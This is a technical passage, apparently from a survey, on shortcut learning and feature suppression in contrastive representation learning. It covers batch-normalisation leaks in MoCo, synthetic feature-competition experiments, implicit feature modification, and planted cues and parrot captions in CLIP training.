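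The trace also counts against the argument that some downstream task might depend on any given shortcut. It records how the computer happened to divide up a batch during training, which is of no use to someone who later uses the encoder to study photographs. The information normally isn't available then anyway, because trained networks usually normalise with fixed averages.

### Removing the trace

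Kaiming He and colleagues address this by shuffling the pictures. Before the second encoder processes the keys, the program puts them in a random order and divides them among the processors. It restores the original order afterwards. The queries are not shuffled, so each picture shares its batch statistics with 31 others as a query and with a mostly different 31 as a key. On average, about four of the 31 are the same, so a weak signal might remain, but the training curves suggest that it does no harm.

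*GraphMoco* (2023) applied MoCo to functions from compiled software, represented as graphs. The program has to merge all the graphs in a batch into one large graph before the encoder can process them, and the usual shuffling did not stop the network from using the shortcut. The researchers instead shuffled the graphs earlier, while the program was assembling the batch, and passed the new order along with the data.

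SimCLR pools batch normalisation statistics across all processors, so the whole batch is normalised with one mean and one standard deviation. The model then can't use differences in these statistics to tell candidates apart. This works because SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch. Pooling would probably be less effective in MoCo, since its queue contains keys from earlier batches with different statistics.

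Layer normalisation avoids the problem by computing the mean and standard deviation within a single example. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* used it for a task in which the network predicts the representation of one patch from other patches of the same image. The network is not supposed to see the target patch, but with batch normalisation the target contributes to the statistics that normalise the visible patches, so information about the answer can leak into them. The researchers found that batch normalisation harmed their large models and hypothesised that this leak was the reason. Adding layer normalisation raised accuracy by about two points, though they also credit it with making training more efficient.

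Batch normalisation can also create a shortcut in audio tasks. *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) describes a network that uses part of a recording to predict the representation of what comes next. Batch normalisation computed its statistics over past and future together, which made the task trivial and training unstable. Switching to a form of normalisation that does not share statistics across the recording solved the problem.

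## Feature suppression: how an easy feature stops others being learned

A network that can match two crops of a photograph by colour may learn little about what the photograph shows. This is an example of feature suppression, in which a model fails to represent one useful feature because another already solves the task. Feature suppression is hard to study in ordinary photographs because nobody knows how much colour, texture and shape each contribute to the matching. Researchers have therefore made datasets with known competing features, one of which they can make stronger or weaker.

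### Three datasets with competing features

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, made three such datasets and trained SimCLR on each. DigitOnImageNet combines ImageNet photographs with MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits. They assigned a digit image to each photograph and copied it to nine fixed places, then cropped and recoloured the result as usual to make the two views, so both views normally show the same digit.

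The researchers varied how many different digit images they used. With more digit images, fewer photographs share each one, so a digit is more useful for matching views. With thousands, it nearly identifies its photograph. As the number grew, the representations became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising ImageNet's categories. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. A network trained on ImageNet's human labels classified the photographs about equally well however many digit images there were, so the decline was not simply due to digits hiding the objects.

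In one version of the MultiDigits dataset, each image has two digits on a 112 by 112 pixel canvas. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranges from 20 to 80. The researchers pretrained a network on these images, then tested how well a linear classifier could recognise a digit of each size shown alone. The table gives the accuracy on the small digit.

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 (%) | Trained on labels (%) |
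|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| 40 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| 60 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| 70 | 19.8 | 74.5 | 99.1 |
| 80 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 |

An untrained network gets about 17% accuracy on the small digit, so at the higher temperature the encoder learned almost nothing about that digit when the other digit on the canvas was 70 or 80 pixels. Accuracy on the other digit never fell below 97.7%.

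Crowding doesn't explain this, because SimCLR still reached about 99% after training with eight digits of equal size on the canvas. Random cropping must sometimes cut the small digit out of a view, but this also happens when both digits are small, and SimCLR learned both in that case.

### How few bits are enough

The RandBit dataset gives the most precise control. Each picture gets a random whole number written in binary, and each digit becomes an extra channel alongside red, green and blue, with the same value at every pixel. The augmentations don't change these channels, so both views of a picture carry the same number. The researchers varied the number of bits.

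On MNIST, linear evaluation accuracy fell quickly once a few bits were added. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the colour channels completely, and the results on ImageNet were similar.

A rough calculation shows why so few bits are enough. In a batch of 1,024 pictures, five random bits allow 32 numbers, so about 32 other pictures share the anchor's number and the encoder still needs the image to choose among them. With ten bits, about one other picture shares it. With 15 bits, only about 3% of pictures share their number with any other, so the image can add almost nothing to the match.

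A larger batch contains more pictures with the same number, but it has to double for every extra bit. Chen, Luo and Li point out that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion pictures, which is larger than most datasets. The damage persisted at every batch size they tried, and also with MoCo's queue of negatives and with losses that push the vectors towards a different overall distribution. Lowering the temperature helped slightly but made the representations worse when there were no extra bits.

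In preliminary experiments, the bits also harmed BYOL, which has no negatives. They did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them. The random number doesn't help to reconstruct the rest of the picture, so the autoencoder still has to represent the image.

These datasets are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. Few cues in real photographs are as clean as a number that no augmentation changes, although the trace of batch statistics in MoCo comes close. The amount of suppression also depends on the method. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) combines CIFAR pictures with MNIST digits and reports an accuracy on the CIFAR part of 0.10 for SimCLR, equivalent to guessing among ten classes, but 0.77 for MoCo-v2, an improved version of MoCo.

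### What counts as suppressing a feature

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) formally define feature suppression in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* They assume that a set of independent features, such as colour, shape and texture, generates each picture. If each picture shows either a triangle or a circle and the other features vary, the encoder produces one distribution of vectors for the triangles and one for the circles. The encoder suppresses shape if the two distributions are identical, because a picture's vector then gives no information about its shape. It distinguishes shape if the distributions do not overlap.

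In symbols, let $\mu(\cdot \mid z)$ be the distribution of the encoder's vectors over all pictures in which the feature has the value $z$.

- The encoder suppresses the feature if $\mu(\cdot \mid z) = \mu(\cdot \mid z')$ for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$.
- It distinguishes the feature if $\mu(\cdot \mid z)$ and $\mu(\cdot \mid z')$ have disjoint supports whenever $z \neq z'$.

Most real encoders do neither. If a classifier can use the vectors to identify the correct one of ten shapes 40% of the time, the clouds of vectors for different shapes differ but may still overlap.

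Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, use a definition closer to linear evaluation. They choose some target functions $h_1, \dots, h_q$ of the input in advance, each with mean zero, and compute how well a linear combination of the encoder's outputs can reproduce each one:

$$e_j(f) = \inf_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_j(X) - a^{\mathsf T}(f(X) - \mathbb{E}f(X))\big)^2\Big]$$

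Here $f(X)$ is the representation of the input $X$, and $a$ is the vector of weights. If the smallest possible error $e_j$ is above zero for at least one target, the encoder suppresses features relative to those targets. This definition counts features as suppressed even if they are present but hard to extract, like the speech information that van den Oord and colleagues could recover only with a hidden layer. It is also very strict, since hardly any real encoder would reproduce every target without error.

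### An optimal encoder can leave a feature out

An encoder can suppress a feature even when it reaches the lowest possible loss, so more training does not necessarily prevent suppression. Robinson and colleagues proved that for any feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the minimum of the InfoNCE loss (Proposition 1).

The proof uses the loss in the limit of infinitely many negatives. Apart from constants, it is

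$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)^{\mathsf T} f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are views of one picture, $x^-$ is a view of a random picture, and $f$ produces vectors of length 1. The squared distance is smallest when both views of a picture get the same vector. The logarithmic term is smallest when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere of all vectors of length 1.

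Suppose that every feature, such as colour or shape, is a point on this sphere, evenly distributed and independent of the other features. An encoder that outputs only a picture's colour would give both views the same vector and spread the vectors evenly, so it would minimise the loss. This encoder distinguishes colour and suppresses shape. An encoder that outputs only shape would do equally well.

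The proposition's assumptions are hard to meet. Ten colours cannot cover a sphere evenly, so an encoder that represented only those colours would put all the pictures at ten points, and it could lower its loss by using shape to spread them out. Real features are also rarely independent. Most bananas are yellow, so an encoder that represents colour carries some information about which objects are bananas. The proposition also assumes unlimited negatives, however, and in a batch of ordinary size a feature only has to separate a few thousand pictures, which should make suppression easier than the proposition implies.

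The encoders in the proof can be any mathematical function, including ones no network would learn. The researchers also assume that two different pictures never produce the same view. An unrestricted encoder could therefore trace a grey view back to its original picture and output the original colour. This means augmentation cannot remove a feature in this setting, although colour distortion clearly can in practice.

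Proposition 1 therefore shows that a low loss does not guarantee a complete representation. It doesn't show that training will produce an encoder that suppresses a feature, or which feature would be missing. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) uses the same argument to attribute suppression to the term that spreads the vectors out, and proposes unbalanced optimal transport, a looser way of matching distributions, to reduce it.

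### Lower loss, worse features

To see whether this happens in practice, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with SimCLR on Trifeature, a dataset from *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020). Each of its 100,000 pictures shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They turned off colour distortion so that colour remained a usable cue. They also trained seven encoders on STL-digits, which overlays nine copies of a digit on each photograph of an object.

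On Trifeature, encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to be better for recognising colour but worse for shape and texture. On STL-digits, encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise digits better and objects worse. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore have been a bad way to find one that recognises shapes or objects well.

These correlations may come partly from how the researchers measured the loss. Their encoders differed in temperature and in the difficulty of their negatives, and they recomputed every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to make the values comparable. This gives an advantage to encoders trained at 0.5, and high temperatures also favoured colour. The sample was also small, with seven encoders.

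### Harder comparisons trade one feature for another

If an encoder relies on colour, comparing pictures of the same colour should force it to use something else. By Proposition 2, under similar assumptions, if the positive and all the negatives have the same value of some feature, any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. For example, when every candidate is a triangle, shape can't identify the match, so the encoder has to use colour or texture.

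Researchers can approximate this situation without knowing the features. An encoder that relies on colour gives similar vectors to pictures of similar colours, so its most confusing negatives are those that share the anchor's colour. Lowering the temperature gives these negatives more weight. Hard negative sampling chooses more of them, to a degree set by a parameter $\beta$.

Robinson and colleagues varied both the temperature and $\beta$ on Trifeature. With a high temperature or a low $\beta$, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature or raising $\beta$ improved shape and texture but made colour worse. On STL-digits, training on the easiest comparisons left the encoder worse at representing objects than before training.

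The two propositions explain both sides of the trade-off, but the loss in accuracy can be small. In the two-digit experiment, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small digit from 24.9% to 88.5% when the larger digit was 60 pixels wide. Accuracy on the larger digit fell only from 99.1% to 98.2%.

### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted to improve some features without losing others. Their method, implicit feature modification, makes each comparison harder by moving vectors instead of changing pictures. If $v$ is the anchor's vector, the program moves the positive's vector away from the anchor and each negative's vector towards it:

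$$v^+ \rightarrow v^+ - \varepsilon v, \qquad v_i^- \rightarrow v_i^- + \varepsilon v$$

These are the changes of size $\varepsilon$ that raise the loss most. Since $v$ has length 1, they lower the positive's similarity to the anchor by exactly $\varepsilon$ and raise each negative's by $\varepsilon$. The program therefore doesn't need to compute any new vectors, only to shift the logits, which are the similarities divided by the temperature:

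$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(v^{\mathsf T}v^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(v^{\mathsf T}v^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{(v^{\mathsf T}v_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Suppose that the positive has a similarity of 0.9, the only negative has a similarity of 0.1, and the temperature is 0.5.

1. The logits are 1.8 and 0.2, so the ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1.6})$, or about 0.18.
2. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the similarities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the logits become 1.6 and 0.4.
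3. The new loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1.2})$, or about 0.26.

The probability of the wrong candidate rises from 17% to 23%, so the encoder keeps training on a comparison it had nearly solved. The method minimises the average of the ordinary and shifted losses, which is 0.22 here.

The researchers interpret the shift as removing whichever features the encoder is using to find the match. They illustrated this by shifting the vector for a photograph of a car and finding the real photograph whose vector was nearest to the result. After a small shift, the nearest photograph showed a different car with a similar pose and colour. Larger shifts changed the pose and colour, then the type of vehicle.

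The formula also has a plainer interpretation. The shift has the same effect as subtracting $2\varepsilon$ from the positive's similarity, because only differences between logits matter. The encoder therefore has to separate the positive from the negatives by a wider margin, but the formula doesn't determine which feature provides that margin. The encoder could widen it by representing colour more precisely, so experiments are needed to show whether it learns other features instead.

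On Trifeature, the method improved recognition of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested, averaged over three training runs. On STL-digits, it improved object recognition only slightly and did not harm digit recognition.

The gains on more realistic data were modest. On ImageNet100, which has a hundred of ImageNet's categories, accuracy with MoCo-v2 rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting of $\varepsilon$ and to 80.7% at the worst, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-100, the best setting raised accuracy from 69.0% to 70.3%. The method adds two lines of code and no noticeable computing time.

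The largest gain came from chest scans of 9,180 people in a study of chronic lung disease. When the researchers used the representations to predict a measure of lung function, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) rose from 0.566 to 0.615. Results for predicting grades of emphysema and breathlessness changed much less, and the researchers note that not all the differences were statistically significant.

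Small gains could mean that the usual augmentations had already removed the worst shortcuts in these datasets, or that the method reduces suppression only a little. Unlike the lens that Minderer and colleagues trained to alter images, the method isn't suited to removing pixel-level cues and doesn't directly show which features it removed.

### Which feature wins

Proposition 1 treats all features alike, but in the experiments colour and large digits repeatedly suppressed other features. Hermann and Lampinen found that they could predict which feature would dominate from the network before training. They trained linear classifiers on the upper layers of untrained networks and found that colour was the easiest feature to extract, followed by shape and then texture. When they then trained networks on labels that two features predicted perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape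 over texture, the same order as before training. The suppressed feature was sometimes harder to extract than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

A network may even rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable hard one. In another experiment, each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the string contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard feature based on exclusive-or, which depends on whether two values differ, so neither value is informative alone. The network relied more on the easy feature, even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time.

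These networks learned from labels, so they are only indirect evidence about contrastive learning. The two-digit experiment fits the pattern, since an untrained network recognises the small digit 16.5% of the time and an 80-pixel digit 29.0% of the time. Robinson and colleagues' results fit only partly, because colour was again the easy feature but their encoders always did better on texture than on shape. This could be because SimCLR crops its pictures, while Hermann and Lampinen did not crop theirs. A crop can cut off most of a shape and still leave enough texture to identify.

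### Why training settles on the easy feature

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, argue that training gets stuck. They start with the best possible encoder that has only a few outputs, which must leave out some information. Adding outputs that are always zero changes none of the similarities, so the loss stays the same and its gradient is still zero. The enlarged encoder is therefore at a local minimum or a saddle point, a flat point from which the loss still falls in some directions. Its loss is also close to the best possible, because the lowest achievable loss hardly falls beyond about 200 outputs.

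The proof shows that training could stop at certain points, but not that it does. Random variation between batches often moves networks off saddle points, and the proof does not establish whether these points are saddle points. The argument also treats suppression as a failure to minimise the loss, but Proposition 1 shows that it can occur at the minimum.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, suggest that many encoders minimize the contrastive loss and that training finds a simple one. They studied a linear encoder trained with the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE, and measured simplicity by the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Each picture in their model contains a class feature (such as dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one of several irrelevant features (such as a background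 of grass or forest).

They proved that if the encoder has too few outputs for all the features, the minimum-norm solution keeps only those with the largest variance. Other solutions with the same loss do represent the class. For example, suppose that there are four features and four outputs, and that the encoder ranks these five quantities:

| Quantity | Value, weak background | Value, strong background |
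|---|---|---|
| Constant term | 1 | 1 |
| Subclass | 1 | 1 |
| First irrelevant feature | 1 | 1 |
| Class | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Second irrelevant feature | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With the weak background, the class feature is among the top four and the encoder learns it. With the strong background, the class feature is unchanged but drops to fifth place, and its weight becomes exactly zero. When Xue and colleagues trained linear encoders by gradient descent, the class feature disappeared at the point the theorem predicts.

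Based on the theorem, using more outputs may reduce suppression. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit added, accuracy on the hundred categories rose from 11.7% at a width setting of 4 to 34.1% at 64 and 38.5% at 128. A wider network also has more capacity, which could itself improve accuracy, so reduced suppression may not explain the whole gain.

A second theorem gives one reason why more outputs do not always help. If each picture has its own irrelevant feature, and the augmentations disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant ones intact, the minimum-norm solution ignores the class however many outputs there are. This resembles the case of 15 random bits, where Xue and colleagues found that a larger encoder did not solve the problem. Their remedy for this case is better augmentation.

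It is unclear how far the theory applies to ordinary networks. Its proofs cover linear encoders, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent finds minimum-norm solutions to such problems.

More recent papers study the order in which networks learn features. According to *Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025), contrastive training that starts with very small outputs behaves at first like a linear process that depends on the spectrum of the data, so strong patterns grow before weak ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that weights grow faster towards common features than towards rare ones early in training. A feature can therefore be suppressed because few pictures contain it, even if it is no more complex than the feature it competes with.

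An early lead can reinforce itself. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) analyses a network that learns to locate two sound sources in a picture by matching sound with image regions. The network's mask, which selects the part of the image that counts in the loss, shifts towards the source whose match starts out slightly stronger. The other source then has almost no effect on training. The mask makes this imbalance stronger than in ordinary contrastive learning.

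The order of learning explains only part of the bias. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that teaching the hard feature first narrows the gap between the easy and hard features without closing it. Part of the remaining gap comes from linear and nonlinear features producing different patterns in the representation, so some apparent suppression may depend on how researchers measure it.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a supervised network stops relying on a shortcut. They treat learning as compression, in which a complex feature takes more bits to describe but may reduce the bits needed to encode the labels. With little data, the simple feature gives the shorter total description. As the data grow, a complex feature that predicts better eventually saves more bits on the labels than its own description adds. The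 paper does not cover contrastive learning. If its argument also applies there, which is speculative, more data can help against an unreliable cue, but not against one that already identifies almost every match, like the 15 random bits.

### Adding reconstruction, and other changes to the loss

The random bits hardly harmed the network that had to reconstruct its input, which suggests a remedy. Li and colleagues added reconstruction to contrastive learning in a method they call predictive contrastive learning. The program hides several patches of each picture, and a second network tries to restore the whole picture from the encoder's output. The total loss is

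$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_p$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the error in the restored pixels, and $\lambda$ is 10. Training begins with reconstruction alone and adds the contrastive loss later. An encoder that ignores a digit will restore its pixels wrongly, so $\mathcal{L}_p$ stays high even if $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low.

They tested the method on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, which places digits on photographs of objects, and on FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Here are the linear evaluation results, with MoCo as the comparison because the new method trains its contrastive part in the same way:

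| Feature | MoCo (%) | With reconstruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 15.7 | 88.3 |
| Background object | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Age | 44.5 | 50.0 |
| Gender | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Ethnicity | 61.9 | 61.2 |

SimCLR's digit accuracy stayed at about 16% when the number of outputs was doubled from 512 to 1,024, so a larger representation was not a substitute for reconstruction.

Robinson and colleagues object that this remedy harms some features to avoid suppressing others. In the table, accuracy did fall by 2.0 points for background objects and 0.7 points for ethnicity, which the model had been learning at the expense of other features. But digit accuracy rose by more than 72 points, so the trade is worthwhile for anyone who needs several features. A more serious limitation, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that reconstruction also preserves details that no later task needs.

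Reconstruction is also less useful when augmentation has already dealt with the main shortcut. On ImageNet with the full set of augmentations, the method reached 71.0% and MoCo reached 71.1%. With random crops alone, the method reached 64.1% and MoCo reached 59.0%.

Fine-tuning also reduced the differences. After fine-tuning on labelled digits, even the encoders that had ignored digits recognised more than 92% of them, and reconstruction added less than a percentage point. Suppression therefore matters most when people use the encoder without retraining it, or have few labels to retrain it with.

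Labels can help if some are available during pretraining. Xue and colleagues combined the ordinary contrastive loss with one that pulls together images of the same class. On MNIST with random bits, this raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%.

Wu and colleagues instead replace the contrastive loss with a measure from classical statistics. They treat each picture in a batch as its own class and maximise the variation between pictures relative to the variation between views of the same picture. The score sums this ratio over separate directions in the representation, so a second feature can still raise it when one feature already separates the pictures. They pretrained a network on about 10,000 images of white blood cells and fine-tuned it to diagnose a rare leukaemia. Their method did better than the self-supervised methods they compared it with, although the final test included only 24 patients.

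## Planted cues in image-caption training

In contrastive learning, a caption can replace the second view of a picture. Websites supply pictures with text already attached, and the network learns to match each picture to its own caption. It only needs to learn enough to distinguish that pair from the others in the batch, which is often much less than the caption describes.

### How CLIP matches pictures to captions

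The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and the researchers trained both from scratch on 400 million pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the program computes the cosine similarity $s$ between every picture and every caption. The loss is InfoNCE in both directions:

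$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(u_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(u_i,t_j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s(u_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(u_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th picture and $t_i$ is the vector for its caption. The first term rewards picking the right caption for a picture, and the second rewards picking the right picture for a caption. After training, CLIP can classify pictures "zero-shot" (without further training) by comparing them with short texts that name the categories.

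Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the words of each caption, which was slow. Predicting only which caption belongs to a picture was about four times as efficient as even simplified word prediction that ignored word order.

The easier task also requires encoders to represent less detail. CLIP's batches contained 32,768 image-caption pairs, so picking out the right caption takes 15 bits of information. One caption might be "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa". If one caption in 200 mentions a dog and one in 200 mentions a sofa, independently of each other, a batch will contain on average fewer than one other caption that mentions both. Encoders that represent dogs and sofas therefore gain little from also representing the colours or the fact that the dog is asleep.

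### Numbers planted in pictures and captions

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) consider a picture with two captions, one mentioning that a car is red and the other that it is on a street. They prove that a representation containing only what the picture shares with one caption must lack something from the other. Their experiments are stronger evidence than this proof, which assumes that training produces such a minimal representation. InfoNCE has no term that discards information, and each picture appears with all its captions in turn, which rewards the encoder for keeping both details.

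The researchers gave each picture a six-digit number, pasted it across the top of the picture in handwritten digits, and added the same digits to the end of each of its captions. The number is unrelated to the picture's content, but it identifies the matching captions. The original content is still there, so encoders that learned everything a picture and its caption share would lose nothing.

The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch, using the InfoNCE loss for both. The data were Flickr30k (31,000 images) and MS-COCO (123,287 images), with five captions per image. To score retrieval, they measured how often a correct match was among the top one, five and ten candidates, both from image to caption and from caption to image, and added the six percentages for a maximum score of 600.

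Both models scored a perfect 600 when the test data included numbers. The table gives their scores, averaged over three runs, on test data without numbers, including results for two remedies.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and caption decoding | With numbers and implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
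| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

(The last column comes from separate runs, in which the scores without a remedy differed by at most 10 points.)

VSE++ did about as well as guessing, so it had learned almost nothing except the numbers. CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning, which means it had lost useful features. When the researchers put numbers only in the pictures or only in the captions, CLIP's scores did not fall and VSE++'s fell only slightly, so the digits did not cause the harm by covering up the pictures. As in the RandBit experiments, scores fell further when the planted numbers carried more bits.

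### Where the two remedies fell short

Caption decoding, which Bleeker and colleagues call latent target decoding, adds a second task. A small network has to use the caption's vector to predict the vector that a separate, pretrained sentence encoder produces for the same caption. A text encoder that kept only the number would fail at this. The method recovered 67% of the points VSE++ had lost on Flickr30k, but only 19% on MS-COCO. For CLIP, it recovered about a quarter of the lost points on each dataset. The recovery may be incomplete because the image encoder has no such task and can still do much of its matching by number.

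Implicit feature modification, which makes each comparison harder by shifting the similarities, recovered 55% of the performance CLIP had lost on Flickr30k and 26% on MS-COCO. It did not help VSE++, perhaps because encoders can achieve the wider margin by reading the digits more reliably. CLIP can use other features from its pretraining, whereas VSE++ starts with none.

Without planted numbers, neither remedy helped CLIP much, but for VSE++, caption decoding added 7 to 11 points and implicit feature modification subtracted 4 to 9. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge that the planted numbers are unrelated to the content of the pairs, so the experiment shows how encoders respond to a perfect cue but not how common such cues are.

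### Captions that repeat visible text

Web pictures contain a natural cue of the same kind. The caption of a book cover often repeats the title, so a model can match the two by reading the text. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call these captions "parrot captions" in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion pictures from LAION-2B, a web dataset widely used to train models like CLIP, and found text in 54.6% of them. In 33.4% of all image-caption pairs, at least one visible word also appeared in the caption. In their introduction, they give the share of such captions as over 90%, but their own counts don't support that figure. On average, 15% of a caption's words were visible in the picture, or 30% if near matches count.

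LAION-2B's selection method probably made the cue more common, because it kept only pairs that CLIP scored as similar. When Lin and colleagues painted out the visible text, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting out areas shaped like the text in other pictures lowered it only to 0.326, so the text itself was raising the scores. In Conceptual 12M, a dataset selected without CLIP, only 6% of caption words were visible in the images.

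To measure the harm, they trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on subsets of 12 million pairs:

| Training pictures | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Average over 38 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 36.0 | 35.4 |
| Only pictures without text | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Only pictures with text | 12.9 | 21.8 |

The problem seems to be captions that repeat the text in a picture, rather than the text itself. In smaller experiments with three million pairs, training on pictures with text that the caption did not repeat gave 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% for a random selection. When every word of the caption was visible in the picture, accuracy was 1.2%. But such captions describe nothing else in the picture, so the low accuracy doesn't show that learning to read text suppressed other learning. The gain of 4.9 points from filtering is a better guide to how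 much these pairs lower accuracy in ordinary web data, although part of it may come from replacing uninformative captions.

Filtering also has a drawback. Lin and colleagues pretrained another image-caption model, BLIP, and tested it on finding the right picture for a caption. Removing pictures with text from the training data raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 48.9% to 50.0%, but lowered it from 56.3% to 31.8% on a benchmark that requires reading. By Noroozi and Favaro's definition, visible text is therefore a shortcut when the downstream task is retrieving ordinary photographs, but not when the task requires reading.

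Medical scans present a related problem because many reports describe the same findings in different words. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) argues that once the encoders have learned the findings, they can lower the loss further only by using cues such as wording, border markers or text in the image. In its experiments, zero-shot classification improved and then got worse while the training loss kept falling.

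### Training in stages

*Learning the Unlearned*, the 2024 paper that combined CIFAR pictures with digits, proposes a remedy called multistage contrastive learning. It works as follows:

1. Train an encoder in the usual way and sort its representations into clusters of similar vectors.
2. Train an encoder again, but take each anchor's negatives only from the anchor's own cluster. These negatives share the features that the first encoder relied on, so the new encoder has to use others.
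3. Cluster the new representations and repeat, choosing negatives that have shared a cluster with the anchor in every earlier stage.
4. Join the vectors from all stages into one long representation.

The last step is necessary because a later encoder may lose the features that earlier ones relied on. The number of stages is limited because each group must be large enough to fill a batch. With ten clusters per stage, three rounds of clustering can divide 12 million pairs into a thousand groups of about 12,000, not much more than the batch size of 8,192 that the researchers used for CLIP.

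The method improved accuracy in image-only models. On CIFAR pictures combined with digits, SimCLR at its best temperature recognised the CIFAR category 29% of the time. Three stages of the method raised this to 87%, while digit accuracy stayed at about 98%. On Trifeature, shape accuracy rose from 81% to 100%, though implicit feature modification reached 99%. On a dataset of faces, the method raised smile detection only from 75% to 79%, while feature dropout, an adversarial method, reached 89%.

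Joining several encoders gives a longer representation and takes more training, which could help regardless of the negatives. One experiment suggests that this is not the main reason for the gain. With only two clusters per stage, the extra length and training did little through stage 4. The encoders still captured little of the CIFAR content, then abruptly switched to it in stage 5.

For CLIP, the researchers kept the text encoder fixed and trained the last six blocks of the image encoder for three more stages on Conceptual 12M. They tested it on MMVP, a set of picture pairs that CLIP represents as nearly identical but people can easily tell apart, such as a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6% with a large vision transformer and from 19.3% to 24.4% with a ResNet-50. For the transformer, accuracy on colour and appearance rose from 40.0%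 to 80.0%, but accuracy on orientation fell from 26.7% to 6.7%.

These gains are less convincing than the image-only ones. The scores imply only 15 pairs per attribute, so the fall in orientation amounts to three pairs. MMVP also consists of pairs chosen because CLIP confuses them, so almost any change to the encoder might help. The paper compares the result with the original CLIP, not with a CLIP given the same extra training with ordinary negatives.

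### Details that newer encoders miss

Encoders have improved since then, but work from 2025 and 2026 finds that they still miss much of the information in captions. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) examines long captions, which usually open with a sentence that summarises the picture. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues argue that this sentence is a shortcut, because it is often enough to match the caption to its picture. When they swapped the first two sentences, retrieval got worse for all four encoders they tested. The largest drop, 8.5 points, was for SigLIP 2, a newer Google model trained with several losses. The swapped captions contain the same information, so the encoders must be using later text less well.

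One remedy is to add training captions that leave out the opening summary. In a version of CLIP adapted to long captions, this raised accuracy at finding the right picture from 75.2% to 80.9% on one benchmark and from 82.7% to 92.6% on another. The full method also shuffles sentences and adds padding, but even with it, SigLIP 2 still lost 6.5 points when the summary came later in the caption.

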